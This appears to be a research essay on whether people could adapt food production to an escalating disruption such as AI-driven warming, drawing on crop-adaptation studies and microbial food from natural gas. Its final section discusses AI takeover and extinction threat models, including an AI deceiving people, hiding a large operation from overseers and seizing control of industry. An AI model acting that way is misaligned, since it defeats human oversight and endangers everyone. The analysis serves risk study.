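This would be very hard to sustain. The response time would have to fall from two years to nine days by the time food production fails in the original example, and crops take months to grow. If three months is the shortest possible response time, the lag reaches the tolerance after 17.5 years, however quickly people improved before that.

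The heat itself would probably end outdoor farming first. Suppose farming outdoors becomes impossible at 12°C of warming, the heat-stress level that Balbi and Lingam use. In the example, the world reaches that point after 14.3 years. Even people who adapted instantly would gain only a year and a half over those with a two-year response time.

People might also run out of places to copy from. When a region warms, its farmers can borrow seed and methods from somewhere already hotter, which is much quicker than developing new ones. This stops working once the region is hotter than any existing farmland. *Failure of the fittest* (Hall, Forien and colleagues, 2026) describes a loosely similar problem in organisms that reproduce without sex. In its model, a population keeps up only through the rare individuals that already suit the current conditions. It collapses when change is too fast for any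 of them to remain, which happens at a lower speed of change than earlier theory predicted. Larger populations can withstand faster change, but the size needed rises steeply. By the paper's leading approximation, if 1,000 individuals are just enough at one speed, a trillion are needed at twice that speed.

How much AI helps people adapt also depends on who controls it. If people still ran an AI-driven economy, the growth that caused the damage would also give them better tools for adapting. After an AI takeover, people could take longer to respond because they might need the AI's permission to move farms or build factories.

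### If a new technology raises the tolerance

Each doubling of the tolerance gives people one more doubling time before the lag exceeds it. In the example, crops that could stand ten times the lag would give them 6.6 more years, and a hundredfold improvement would give them 13. The model assumes that the new crops are ready before the lag reaches the old tolerance.

People could instead slow the change that their crops experience. The biological counterpart is plasticity, an individual's ability to adjust to its surroundings without genetic change. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) worked out how the critical speed depends on plasticity. According to Kopp and Matuszewski, plasticity in effect slows the environmental change that a population experiences. Buildings that protected crops from half of every degree of warming would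 do the same for farming. If the change is exponential, this too would gain people exactly one doubling time.

To keep up indefinitely, people would need a series of such advances, each as large as everything achieved before it. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* reaches the related conclusion that growing cities need major innovations at an ever faster rate to avoid stagnation or collapse. In the farming model, tolerance must double every two years, from 3°C to 6°C, then 12°C and 24°C. The later steps are so large that the model would hardly describe farming any more.

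The exception would be food production that didn't depend on outside conditions at all. It could tolerate any deterioration in them, so the formula would give no date of failure. Such independence would require sealing off the energy supply, water and spare parts as well as the crops.

### If growth stops

Of the three possibilities, an end to growth changes the conclusion most. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (Barker, Fleurantin and colleagues, 2026) modelled a species whose habitat moves to a new location and then stays there. If the distance was short relative to the habitat's size, the species survived however fast the habitat moved. Beyond a certain distance, the species died out if the habitat moved faster than a critical speed, even though it could have lived in the new location.

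The farming model gives a similar result. People can cope with total warming below the 3°C tolerance however fast it happens, and with 6°C of warming if it takes at least 3.2 years. So if an AI economy stopped growing early enough, people might survive the change even if the growth had been very fast.

A one-year difference in when the speed of warming levels off can determine whether food production fails. In the original example, if the speed levels off after 11 years, the lag settles at 2.7°C, just within the tolerance. If the speed levels off after 12 years, the lag rises toward 3.8°C and food production fails after 13.3 years, only six months later than if the speed had kept increasing.

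It isn't enough for the rate of warming to level off, because the temperature would still be rising. At the rate reached after 11 years, the world would pass 12°C of warming within another six years. Factories could cause this steady warming by emitting carbon dioxide at a constant rate. People would be safe only if the temperature also stopped rising before it became too hot to farm.

A sudden reversal could be dangerous too. Ritchie and colleagues show that a system which has adjusted to new conditions can tip when they return quickly to their old level. For example, an AI might use orbital mirrors to shade an overheated Earth. If people had adapted to the cooler temperature and the mirrors then failed, the temperature could jump by several degrees within a few years. Waste heat is less of a worry here because the ocean would cool slowly after the machines stopped, so farmers would have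 more time to change their crops back.

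## How well has farming kept up with change that does not stop?

Farmers already have to keep up with global warming, a disruption that keeps getting worse. It is far slower than the warming an industrial expansion might cause, but it shows how farmers respond in practice, when they have bills to pay.

The broadest evidence comes from Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*. They collected harvest records for maize, soybeans, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum from 12,658 regions in 54 countries. They compared how much yields fell in hot weather across regions with different climates, incomes and irrigation, to estimate the combined effect of what farmers do to cope with heat without listing each method. If two regions normally have similar weather and harvests but one loses less in a heatwave, its farmers are probably doing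 something that helps, such as growing a hardier variety.

*Staple crops yields face ‘substantial losses’ in warming world* (Viglione, 2025) reports that, with moderate emissions, yields in 2098 would be 12.7% lower if farmers changed nothing and 11.2% lower with adaptation and rising incomes. Adaptation and rising incomes together therefore offset about 12% of the loss. With very high emissions, they offset 23% in 2050 and 34% by the end of the century. Farmers presumably adapt more when the heat is worse, but the remaining losses still grow with every degree of warming.

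Rich farming regions, which grow much of the world's food, adapt least. In the moderate scenario, adaptation reduces Africa's loss from 16% to 11.6%, but North America's only from 21.0% to 20.8%. Farmers in mild climates have mostly chosen the varieties with the highest yields, and switching to hardier ones would cost them money or reduce their normal harvest.

The method is better at measuring how far people adapt than how fast. It assumes that farmers in a warming region will come to behave like farmers with similar incomes in places that are already hot. Those farmers may have had generations to work out what to grow, so the 34% figure is probably too high for people who are still catching up. Jyoti Singh, a climate and crop modeller at Columbia University, also told Viglione that a model built on past data can't cover the full range of possible futures.

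Simulations of crop growth suggest that farmers could adapt much better than they have. In *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change*, the average yield loss is 11% without adaptation and 4.6% with it, so adaptation offsets about 58% of the loss. Simulated farmers probably do better than real ones partly because they adopt a better method as soon as the modeller adds it.

### Heat on American farms

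Burke and Emerick (2016), in *Adaptation to Climate Change*, tested whether American farmers had adapted over time. Between 1980 and 2000, some counties in the eastern United States warmed by more than 1.1°C while others cooled slightly. In Iowa, Lee County warmed by more than 0.5°C, and Mahaska County, 80 miles away, cooled by about 0.3°C.

Burke and Emerick compared the damage from a hot year, when farmers have little time to respond, with the damage from extra heat that built up over two decades. The American Economic Association's *Can American agriculture adapt to a hotter climate?* (2016) reports that each additional 24 hours above 29°C cut maize yields by 0.56% in the short run and 0.44% in the long run. The long-run loss was about 20% smaller for maize and 32% smaller for soybeans, but neither difference was statistically significant. Total crop revenue held up no better, so farmers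 don't seem to have made up the loss by switching crops. Burke and Emerick concluded that adaptation had offset less than half of the damage and more likely none.

The economist Emanuele Massetti objected in *Did farmers in the Eastern US adapt to climate change?* (2015) that they should first have asked whether the climate had changed at all. They had compared average weather in 1978–82 with average weather in 1998–2002, he pointed out, and a five-year average can be high by chance. The differences between counties probably came from natural fluctuations in ocean temperatures and winds. A farmer in Lee County had no strong reason to think the hot summers would last, so not paying for irrigation might have been sensible. But the early years of an escalating disruption could also look like a run of bad luck.

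A wider study, *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?* (Burke, Zahid and colleagues, 2024), examined 21 effects of climate on farming, health, violence and the economy over the last half century, and estimated whether the same change in climate did less harm in later decades. Six effects had weakened, including those of heat on American maize and European wheat. Five had grown stronger, including those on Brazilian maize and soybeans, and the other ten showed no clear change. Most of the decline in American maize's sensitivity to heat came early in the period, with little since.

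The Breakthrough Institute's *No, Our Adaptation to Global Warming Is Not Largely Fictional* disputes measuring adaptation by losses relative to the average harvest of the time. Brazilian soybean yields have tripled. If a field used to yield one tonne and lost 10% in a hot year, the farmer kept 0.9 tonnes. If it now yields three tonnes and loses 20%, the farmer keeps 2.4 tonnes, even though the crop has become more sensitive to heat. This is a fair point about how much food people have, but it is less reassuring about a fast disruption, since yields took decades to triple.

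### Why new seed arrives late

New varieties take a long time to reach farmers. In *Current warming will reduce yields unless maize breeding and seed systems adapt*, Challinor, Koehler and colleagues (2016) estimated that the process takes 34 years in the slowest case for maize in Africa. Of those 34 years, breeders spend four choosing parent plants and nine breeding from them. The other 21 go on official tests, producing and selling the seed, and waiting for farmers to adopt it.

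The climate keeps warming in the meantime. Maize matures sooner in warmer weather, so it has less time to absorb sunlight and produces less grain. A variety that ripened at the right time on the breeder's plot in 2015 would ripen too early on a farm in 2049, and farmers would typically keep growing it for another 13 years. With very high emissions, the mismatch would reduce maize yields by about 2.5–5% across most of Africa in the slowest case.

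Governments could shorten the process considerably, because most of the delay has little to do with biology. They could simplify the tests, share results across borders and subsidise the new seed. The breeding itself is harder to speed up. Even with modern methods, good parent plants and two growing seasons a year, Challinor and colleagues allow six years for it. Breeding alone therefore takes at least three times as long as the two-year response time in the earlier lag model.

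Breeders can also breed for future temperatures by testing plants in greenhouses or at hotter sites. For lowland African maize that farmers will start growing in 2049, Challinor and colleagues suggest breeding for temperatures 0.5°C above those at the start. They chose a cautious target because a crop bred for too much warming might still be growing when the rains end.

Breeders have a much harder time choosing a target temperature when warming accelerates. If warming starts at 0.03°C a year and the rate doubles every two years, the world is about 5.5°C warmer after twelve years. A breeder who thought the rate doubled every two and a half years would have prepared seed for only 2.9°C of warming.

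Some adjustments don't need new seed, but they achieve less. *Adapting agriculture to climate change through growing season adjustments* (2021) estimates that by the end of the century, farmers at a typical maize site in China would plant two to six days earlier and have a growing season three to six days shorter, which would avoid up to 9% of the damage from climate change. CCAFS's *Climate change will reduce maize yields unless breeding and seed systems adapt* points out that no variety or planting date helps if the rains fail completely.

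### The Dust Bowl

In the 1930s, drought and dust storms ruined large areas of farmland on the American Plains. Many places lost more than three-quarters of their topsoil, and for the farmers this loss was permanent, even though the drought was a one-off shock.

In *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl*, Hornbeck (2012) compared 779 counties with different amounts of erosion, matching those in the same state that had been similar before the disaster. By 1940, farmland values in the worst-hit counties had fallen 30% and farm revenue per acre 27%, relative to counties with little erosion. Changes in farming eventually recovered less than a quarter of the initial loss, and land values were still about as far behind in 1978–92 as they had been in 1940.

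Government advisers had recommended that farmers switch to hay and pasture, which suffer less than wheat when the soil is thin, but most of the switching came 15 to 30 years later. Lack of credit may explain part of the delay, since eroded counties that had more banks before the disaster turned cropland into pasture sooner. But these counties were no quicker to replace wheat with hay, and farmers elsewhere on the Plains remained slow to adjust through the 1940s, after the Great Depression had ended.

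Plant breeders responded much faster. Moscona (2025), in *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention*, counted the new varieties released for each crop and found that breeders had shifted towards the worst-affected crops within a decade. For a typical crop, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to erosion led to about 18% more new varieties. Private seed companies did much of this work, and Moscona found no sign that federal breeding programmes had changed direction.

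The new seed also seems to have worked. Breeders had the most incentive to help a county when farmers elsewhere on the Plains were struggling with the same crops. In the counties where this incentive was strongest, the Dust Bowl caused almost no lasting loss of land value. This is compatible with Hornbeck's result, which averages places that received very different amounts of help. It is also the best evidence here that people can adapt to a severe change within years instead of generations.

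The breeders had one advantage: the damage stopped growing when the storms ended, so a variety that suited the damaged soil one year would still suit it ten years later. Innovation has achieved less against continuing warming. Moscona and Sastry (2023), in *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?*, estimate that innovation has offset 20% of the potential losses in American farmland value since 1960 and could offset 13% of the damage projected by 2100.

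### Moving somewhere better

Many people dealt with the Dust Bowl by leaving. By 1940, the population of the worst-hit counties had fallen by 12% relative to counties with little erosion, and it kept falling through the 1950s. Some of this decline happened because fewer people moved in.

Migration seems to have protected people better than changes in farming protected farms. Unemployment in the worst-hit counties was only one percentage point higher by 1940. In Hornbeck's *Dust Bowl Migrants*, the effect on average wages in 1939 is very small compared with the lasting damage to the land.

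But migration helped only because the rest of the country still had food and jobs. In a worldwide disruption, people leaving a failing region would have to find one that was failing more slowly, and many others would be trying to move there too.

Moving crops has a similar limit, as it would after a nuclear war. *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes* estimates how much of today's cropland would have a suitable climate for each of 30 food crops. For starchy roots such as cassava, the area shrinks by 3% at 1.5°C of global warming and by up to 43% at 4°C. These net figures already include cropland that becomes suitable as the climate warms. Farmers might find more land outside today's cropland, but they would have to clear it first and might have to compete for it with an expanding AI economy.

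### Soft and hard limits

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, distinguishes between soft and hard limits to adaptation. At a soft limit, there may be ways to prevent intolerable harm, but people can't use them yet, often because they lack money, technology or a functioning government. At a hard limit, no adaptation could prevent the harm.

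In its 2022 assessment, the IPCC concluded that some people, including smallholder farmers on several continents, had already reached soft limits. Some ecosystems, such as certain coral reefs, had reached hard limits. It expected several staple crops to reach soft limits in many growing areas by 2°C of warming, particularly in the tropics. It also thought that above 1.5°C, freshwater shortages could become a hard limit for small islands and for regions that depend on melting snow and ice.

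A soft limit can act as a hard one if conditions change fast enough. Suppose a region will be too hot for its present maize in five years, but a new variety that could keep its farms going would take 20 years to breed and distribute. The farmers would lose their harvests before the new maize arrived. A limit is also soft only if someone can supply the missing money or technology. Rich countries can pay for irrigation in poor ones today, but they might not after an AI takeover, when they could be short of food themselves.

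### Would people respond faster in an emergency?

Farmers would probably adapt faster in an emergency. Most of the farmers in these studies did not face one, and many had little reason to pay for hardier seed. No government was trying to get new seed into every field within two seasons. The simulations also suggest that farmers have options they aren't using.

The Dust Bowl is a reason for caution. Farmers there had lost a quarter of their revenue and knew what the experts recommended, but they still took decades to adapt. People in a worse disaster might also be short of credit, as well as fuel and fertiliser.

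Warming in the earlier farming example also reached more than 25 times the rate in the fastest-warming counties in Burke and Emerick's study. Those counties warmed by a little over 0.05°C a year, while warming in the example reached about 1.5°C a year before food production failed.

A short calculation shows how much time the measured amounts of adaptation would buy. Suppose that the damage doubles every T years and adaptation always offsets a share s of it. The remaining damage is then 1 − s times what it would have been, and it reaches any given level later by

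T · log₂[1/(1 − s)]

| Estimate | Share offset | Time gained if damage doubles every 2 years | Time gained if damage doubles every 32 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hultgren and colleagues, moderate emissions, end of century | 12% | 4 months | 6 years |
| Moscona and Sastry, US innovation since 1960 | 20% | 8 months | 10 years |
| Hornbeck, upper limit for the Dust Bowl | 25% | 10 months | 13 years |
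| Hultgren and colleagues, very high emissions, end of century | 34% | 14 months | 19 years |
| Crop simulations | 58% | 2.5 years | 40 years |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, since some refer to harvests and others to land values. But offsetting even the highest share would delay the damage by little more than one doubling time. To keep the remaining damage from growing, people would have to offset a larger share each time the total damage doubled. Starting from 34%, they would need to offset 67% after one doubling, 84% after two and 92% after three.

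## Can food be produced independently of the outside environment, and for how long?

People don't have to adapt as fast as the environment changes if they can make food that doesn't depend on it. A steel tank of microbes can produce the same food whether the fields outside are frozen, scorched or covered with solar panels, as long as people can still supply it with gas, electricity and spare parts.

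In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), Adin Richards worked out what it would take to produce food independently of the outside environment. Richards did part of the work at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. In the main scenario, every crop in the United States dies at once and nobody can ever grow another outdoors. People also can't fish, use wood or import anything. But the disaster kills nobody directly, and every factory, power station and road still works. Richards meant this as an idealised worst case for farming, and it doesn't describe any particular threat.

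### Twenty-two months of food

American food stores are at their lowest in September, just before the maize and soybean harvests. Richards assumes that, to stretch these stores, everyone eats 2,100 kcal a day, consumers waste 13% of their food instead of 33%, and no edible crops go to animals or biofuel. Food would then last 21 to 22 months starting from the September stores, or almost 70 months starting from the December stores, after the harvests.

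| Food available in September | Days it would feed the country |
|---|---|
| Stored crops | 617 |
| Stored animal products | 24 |
| Live animals | 44 |
| Total | 685 |

The live animals hold about 165 days' worth of meat, but most of it would go to waste because they would starve within days without feed. At normal rates, slaughterhouses would need about 60 days to process the chickens and 214 days to process the pigs. If people could also fish and turn wood into sugar, food would last about four more months.

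Few countries could copy this plan, because the United States stores much more food per person than most.

### Why microbes, and why gas

Richards looked for a food that the country could make in bulk without first expanding several other industries, but most candidates did not meet this requirement.

| Food | What it would take to feed the whole United States |
|---|---|
| Crops under lamps | Almost 7 times present US electricity production |
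| Crops in sealed high-tech greenhouses | 125% of US electricity |
| Algae under lamps | 1.7 times US electricity and 35 times US potassium production |
| Fat made from natural gas | 7% of US gas, plus synthetic glycerol, which the country doesn't make |
| Microbes grown on methanol | 20 times US methanol production |
| Microbes grown on hydrogen and carbon dioxide | 3 times US hydrogen production |
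| Microbes grown on natural gas | 16% of US gas production |

The last option uses bacteria that eat methane, the main component of natural gas. Companies already sell the dried bacteria as feed for fish and livestock. A factory supplies methane, oxygen and dissolved nutrients to a tank of bacteria and cools the tank as they grow. It then separates the bacteria from the liquid, heats them to make them safe for people to eat, and dries them.

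Feeding the country would take about 73 million tonnes of this a year, from roughly 700 plants. Building the plants would cost $530 billion (1.9% of GDP), and running them would cost $130 billion a year and use about 6% of US electricity.

Richards estimates that US gas reserves could feed the present population this way for over five centuries. This would use about 16% of present gas production each year, so the total equals about 80 years of present production. The reserve would therefore last for centuries only if people stopped most other uses of gas. It would last about 80 years if total gas use stayed at its present level, and about six if use doubled every year.

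The United States also has an unusual amount of gas. It produces about a quarter of the world's supply and has about 4% of the world's people, so at the same rate, feeding everyone would take roughly all the gas the world now produces. García Martínez and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that the world's gas could supply at most nearly three times everyone's calories, but feeding everyone would still take about a third of it.

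### Whether the factories could open in time

Time is a more serious problem than gas or money. Synonym Bio, which helps finance and develop biological manufacturing, drew up a construction schedule using equipment makers' delivery times. A first plant would take almost 50 months, and a repeat of an existing design about 42. Richards reduced these times to 28.8 and 22.4 months by assuming that builders would work around the clock, skip permits and shorten testing. Richards acknowledges that some of these savings are guesses.

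A simple rule connects the schedule to the stores. If N plants of equal size open t₁, t₂, … t_N months after the disaster, then the food that people must take from the stores, in months of normal need, is the average opening date:

S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

After a September disaster, S is at most about 22.5 months, so the plan only just works if all 700 plants open on the best date for a repeat design. The date for a first plant is more realistic, because gas-fed plants this large were still proposals when Richards wrote. That date is about six months too late. Body fat could cover part of the gap. By Richards's figures, the average American adult could lose about 30 kg before becoming underweight, equivalent to about 110 days of food.

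Getting the equipment could cause further delays. The plants would need spray dryers worth about 16 times what American manufacturers sell in a year, and industrial chillers worth over 60 times annual sales. Richards hopes other industries could switch to making this equipment, as a Ford parts factory switched to ventilators in 2020 and made 50,000 in five months. But ventilators are small, whereas each food plant would need about $43 million worth of spray dryers.

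A December disaster would be much easier to survive, since 70 months is long enough to build even a first plant at the ordinary pace. Building one plant in advance could save about six months on all the others, which is roughly the size of the September gap.

### What the diet would lack

People would get enough calories from the microbes but couldn't live on them alone. A day's worth of the current product contains about 380 g of protein, and Richards calculates that an adult who has lost weight could tolerate at most about half that. The product also contains about five times the recommended limit of copper, although that limit may be overcautious. It has too little potassium, fibre and vitamins A and E. It seems to have no vitamin C and almost none of the two essential fats, omega-3 and omega-6.

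Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Factories can make vitamin C from glucose, and the country's existing sugar stocks would be enough to do this for about 40 years. Other bacteria that live on methane make large amounts of the substance the body turns into vitamin A.

The fats are harder to supply. A daily portion of 43–72 g of dried duckweed, a small water plant, would provide enough omega-3, but growing that much for everyone in closed tubes might take four times the potassium that the country produces. The soybeans in storage in September contain only about six weeks' worth of omega-3. Nobody knows how long a whole population could go without omega-3.

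*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* reaches the more hopeful conclusion that mixtures of resilient foods could prevent life-threatening deficiencies. But those diets are for a nuclear winter, in which people would still have seaweed and some crops. After a total loss of plants, people would have fewer foods to combine.

### What makes a permanent loss survivable

If Richards is roughly right, a rich country with plenty of natural gas could replace all its food production from farming before its stored food ran out, and so could survive losing its farming permanently.

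Producing food independently of the outside environment depends on industry staying intact and the disruption getting no worse. A gas-fed food factory doesn't need sunlight or rain, but it still needs many other things from outside.

| Input | Amount needed to feed the United States | Effect of heat or pollution | Effect of competition from an AI economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 16% of production | Small while wells and pipelines still work | Power stations and chemical plants burn through the reserve |
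| Electricity | 6% of production | Power stations and cables carry less in hot weather | Data centres and factories take the supply |
| Cooling | Over 60 years' worth of chiller sales | Chillers use more electricity for the same work | Data centres need chillers too |
| Stainless steel | 53% of a year's production, once | Polluted air and water corrode equipment sooner | Reactors and other machinery use the same metal |
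| Spare parts | A constant supply | Equipment wears out faster | Suppliers switch to parts for other machines |
| Fertiliser | 16 million tonnes of ammonia a year | Small while ammonia plants still work | Other chemical plants want the same gas |
| Transport | About 200,000 tonnes of food a day | Heat and floods damage roads and railways | Trucks and fuel go to other cargo |

Hotter outside air would affect the plants mainly through their cooling. Chillers use 55% of a plant's electricity because the bacteria give off heat as they grow. In an ideal chiller, the electricity needed to remove a given amount of heat is proportional to the temperature difference between the outside air and the water being cooled.

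Suppose the chillers cool water to 10°C while the air is at 30°C. If the air warms by 12°C, the temperature difference grows from 20°C to 32°C, and the chillers need 60% more electricity. The plant's total use rises by a third, which would raise the combined use of all the food plants to about 8% of present US electricity. A plant that couldn't get the extra power would have to cut its output by up to three-eighths.

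Factories that grow bacteria for food could therefore keep running in heat that would end outdoor farming. At 12°C of warming, the heat might endanger the staff more than the bacteria. Similarly, filters can clean the air and water that enter a factory, but its workers and the people it feeds would still breathe polluted air elsewhere.

Shortages are more dangerous because a plant needs all of its inputs at once. The share of people who can be fed is the smallest value of a/r among the inputs, where a is the amount of an input that people can get and r is the amount needed to feed everyone.

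For example, suppose an expanding AI economy halves the amount of every input left for people every two years, starting from present US production, and people put everything left into food. Electricity would fall short after 8.2 years and gas after 5.3. Nitrogen would be short from the start, because all the nitrogen fertiliser the country makes would grow only about 93% of the bacteria it needs. Bacteria with less protein would need less nitrogen, but even halving the amount needed would delay the shortage by only two years.

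### Who decides where the gas goes

Richards assumes that people can direct the whole of American industry towards food. If they could still do so during an industrial expansion, the expansion would ruin the climate but make it easier to produce plenty of food. AI-run factories could make the missing chillers and dryers. Even growing crops under lamps would become practical. This would take almost seven times the electricity the US uses now, but only about 5% of the supply after seven doublings.

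Gas-fed food could become unaffordable for some people if they had to bid against AI systems for the same inputs. At today's prices it would be cheap, at about $390 per person per year to run the plants and $1,600 per person to build them. But if AI demand made the price of everything a plant uses double every year, the annual running cost would pass $10,000 per person in under five years. People who owned part of the AI economy might be able to keep paying, but those who had relied on wages that no longer existed would not.

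A government could protect the food supply by passing a law that sets gas aside for food production. Producing fifty years of food for the United States would take about eight years of gas production at the current rate, which is a tenth of the reserve that Richards's estimate implies. Prices wouldn't matter as long as everyone obeyed the law.

After an AI takeover, neither money nor law would protect the factories. The AI could send the gas elsewhere, or just take another input. The bacteria need magnesium, for example, which the United States mines at only one site, in Utah.

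Growth does help people in one way, by shrinking the share of the world's energy needed to feed them. Making food from gas for everyone on Earth would take about a quarter of the energy the world uses today, but only about 0.3% of the energy used by an economy a hundred times larger. The AI would give up less and less by leaving people that energy, and some people expect that it might go further and shelter them itself. But by then people would depend on the AI allowing them to eat, however good their factories were.

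### How long a small group could last

If society collapsed, a small group might try to run its own plant. It could find gas fairly easily, because 31 American wells each produce enough to feed about a million people, but keeping the machinery running would be much harder.

| What the group depends on | How long it would last without outside industry |
|---|---|
| A standby generator running non-stop | 1 to 3 years |
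| Main parts of a power station | 2 to 5 years |
| Grain in good storage | Over 10 years |
| Inverters, which make solar power usable on the grid | 10 to 15 years |
| Solar panels | 25 to 30 years |

The power-station figures come from recommended replacement schedules, so some parts might last longer, but the group would still run out of working machinery centuries before it ran out of gas.

Stored grain would be a better choice for a group that only had to outlast a one-off shock. In September, the average commercial grain store in the United States holds enough to feed a thousand people for over 20 years, if none of it spoiled. People have kept grain underground for more than a decade without electricity. A group that controlled one full store could get most of its calories from it throughout a nuclear winter without growing anything, although it would need other sources of vitamins and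 would have to keep everyone else out.

### Islands

Islands offer some protection without sealed buildings, because the sea moderates their climate and makes them hard to reach. Boyd and Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, looked for island nations that could still feed themselves in a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot. Of the 38 they checked, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu would produce 2,200 kcal per person per day. Australia would have enough left over to feed tens of millions more people.

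Boyd and Wilson doubted that food alone would keep an industrial society going. New Zealand produces only about three-quarters of the energy it uses. Without trade, it could run short of refined fuel and of parts that nobody in the country can make. Boyd and Wilson thought the country might revert to something like 18th-century farming.

New Zealand's large food surplus is also fragile. Most of it is dairy products such as milk powder, which depend on imported diesel and fertiliser, daily milk collection and big factories. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (Wilson, Payne and Boyd, 2023) examines whether frost-resistant crops could feed the country instead. At present levels of production, these crops would fall 26% short of people's needs even without a nuclear winter, and 71% short in the most severe one. Farmers could plant more of them,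 and wheat and carrots would feed the country on the least land. But farmers import much of what they would need, including seed and machinery parts.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on how different places would cope with nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroids, cyberattacks, solar storms and pandemics. It found no place that could withstand all of these threats. Australia came up most often as resilient, partly because researchers have studied it and New Zealand more than other countries. Even these two could struggle without imported medicine, fuel and fertiliser.

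The review also found that many traits that help in one catastrophe can be weaknesses in another. Isolation helps an island keep out a pandemic, but leaves it far from help when its power grid fails. A large industrial base can make resilient foods when sunlight is reduced, but tends to rely on digital systems that a cyberattack could disable.

None of these disasters keeps growing, and an island's advantages would help less in one that did. Even if the ocean halved an island's warming, the island would warm by the same amount just one doubling time later. The islanders might also lose their imports long before the heat became a problem, if an AI economy competed for the same fuel and parts.

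### Sealed refuges

A sealed refuge could keep out people, heat and polluted air. By Richards's estimates, growing crops under lamps inside it would take about 10 kW of electricity per person, day and night, or about 10 MW for a thousand people. Gas-fed microbes would need only about 90 W per person if a small plant could match the efficiency of a large one. But they would also need about a third of a tonne of gas per person each year, so the refuge would need its own gas well or a pipeline.

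The refuge would also have to withstand whatever happened outside, and under an escalating disruption that would keep getting worse. Suppose that people keep the inside at 25°C while the air outside is at 30°C. Heat leaks in at a rate proportional to the 5°C difference. The electricity that an ideal chiller needs to remove each unit of that heat is also proportional to the difference. The power needed for cooling therefore grows with the square of the difference. If the difference doubles every two years, the demand rises like this:

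| Time | Temperature outside | Power needed for cooling, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30°C | 1 |
| 2 years | 35°C | 4 times |
| 4 years | 45°C | 16 times |
| 6 years | 65°C | 64 times |

Better insulation that halved the heat leak would give the refuge one more year. The builders could install 64 times the cooling at the start, but they would have to guess how far the warming would go. If they guessed too low, the people inside would have to get more chillers, generators and insulation from industry outside.

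The refuge would need only repairs after a permanent loss, but if the disruption kept escalating, it would need support from an industry that could expand about as fast as the damage. After an AI takeover, only the AI's own industry would be growing that fast.

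## Where do people who disagree about AI extinction part on this question?

People who disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction start from different assumptions about who controls the planet, and they rarely argue about farming. Some ask whether an AI could kill everyone while people are still in control. Others imagine that an AI has already taken over and ask whether it would leave people anywhere to live.

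### Killing everyone on purpose

In 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND tried to work out how an AI could wipe out humanity. They started from the hypothesis that it couldn't, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether an AI could use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone, rather than just cause society to collapse, and set aside whether it would want to.

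The nuclear case supports their hypothesis well. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, it couldn't hit everyone directly or irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive the nuclear winter, and a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the planet. The team couldn't rule out extinction by an engineered pandemic, but the AI would have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

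The findings on climate change were less reassuring. If an AI only sped up ordinary warming, people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The team's report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The report adds that it is unclear how AI would help bring this about.

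These gases last much longer than soot. Nearly all the soot would be gone after ten years, while a gas with an e-folding time of 500 years would still be at 98% of its initial level, and at 82% after a century. For anyone alive at the time, the loss would be permanent. RAND's results therefore suggest that adaptable people could outlast even a very large one-off shock, but not a large enough permanent loss.

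Vermeer also says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. With the gases, this is because an AI would have to hide such a large operation from people who would otherwise stop it. That makes sense while people control the factories, but after a takeover the AI would no longer need to hide the operation.

RAND lists four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction: the aim to cause it, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. An AI economy big enough to overheat the Earth would already control key physical systems and run without human maintainers. It wouldn't need to deceive anyone, or to aim at extinction, because the heat is a by-product. RAND's three scenarios don't include waste heat or the loss of farmland to machines, so its conclusion about accidents doesn't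 cover them.

AI's dependence on human maintainers is a good reason to doubt that it could kill everyone in the near future. If it killed most people today, the power stations and data centres it runs on would almost certainly shut down, and the attack would end as a one-off shock. People would lose this protection once robots could run the power stations, which Binder's estimates of rapid growth also require.

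The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that informs the public about such risks, replied to RAND that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI could take control in a similar way and cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace. The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods.

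The Observatory is right that taking control is easier than killing everyone. People who survived one nuclear winter would still be living under the same AI, and RAND acknowledges in its report that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. But loss of control doesn't make extinction inevitable, because what happens next depends on the aims of the side that takes control. Most Dutch people survived the German occupation, while about three-quarters of the country's Jews did not, because the occupiers set out to murder them.

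### Would an AI stop growing by itself?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks it's implausible that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. But he doesn't expect people to survive by adapting. If AI systems had effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), agree with him on this point.

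In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) explains why he doesn't expect an AI to settle for a modest amount of energy. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies also train AI systems to solve hard problems, which rewards persistence. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor if that took the least effort. And an AI with a hundred goals would keep seeking energy if more of it could always advance even one of them slightly.

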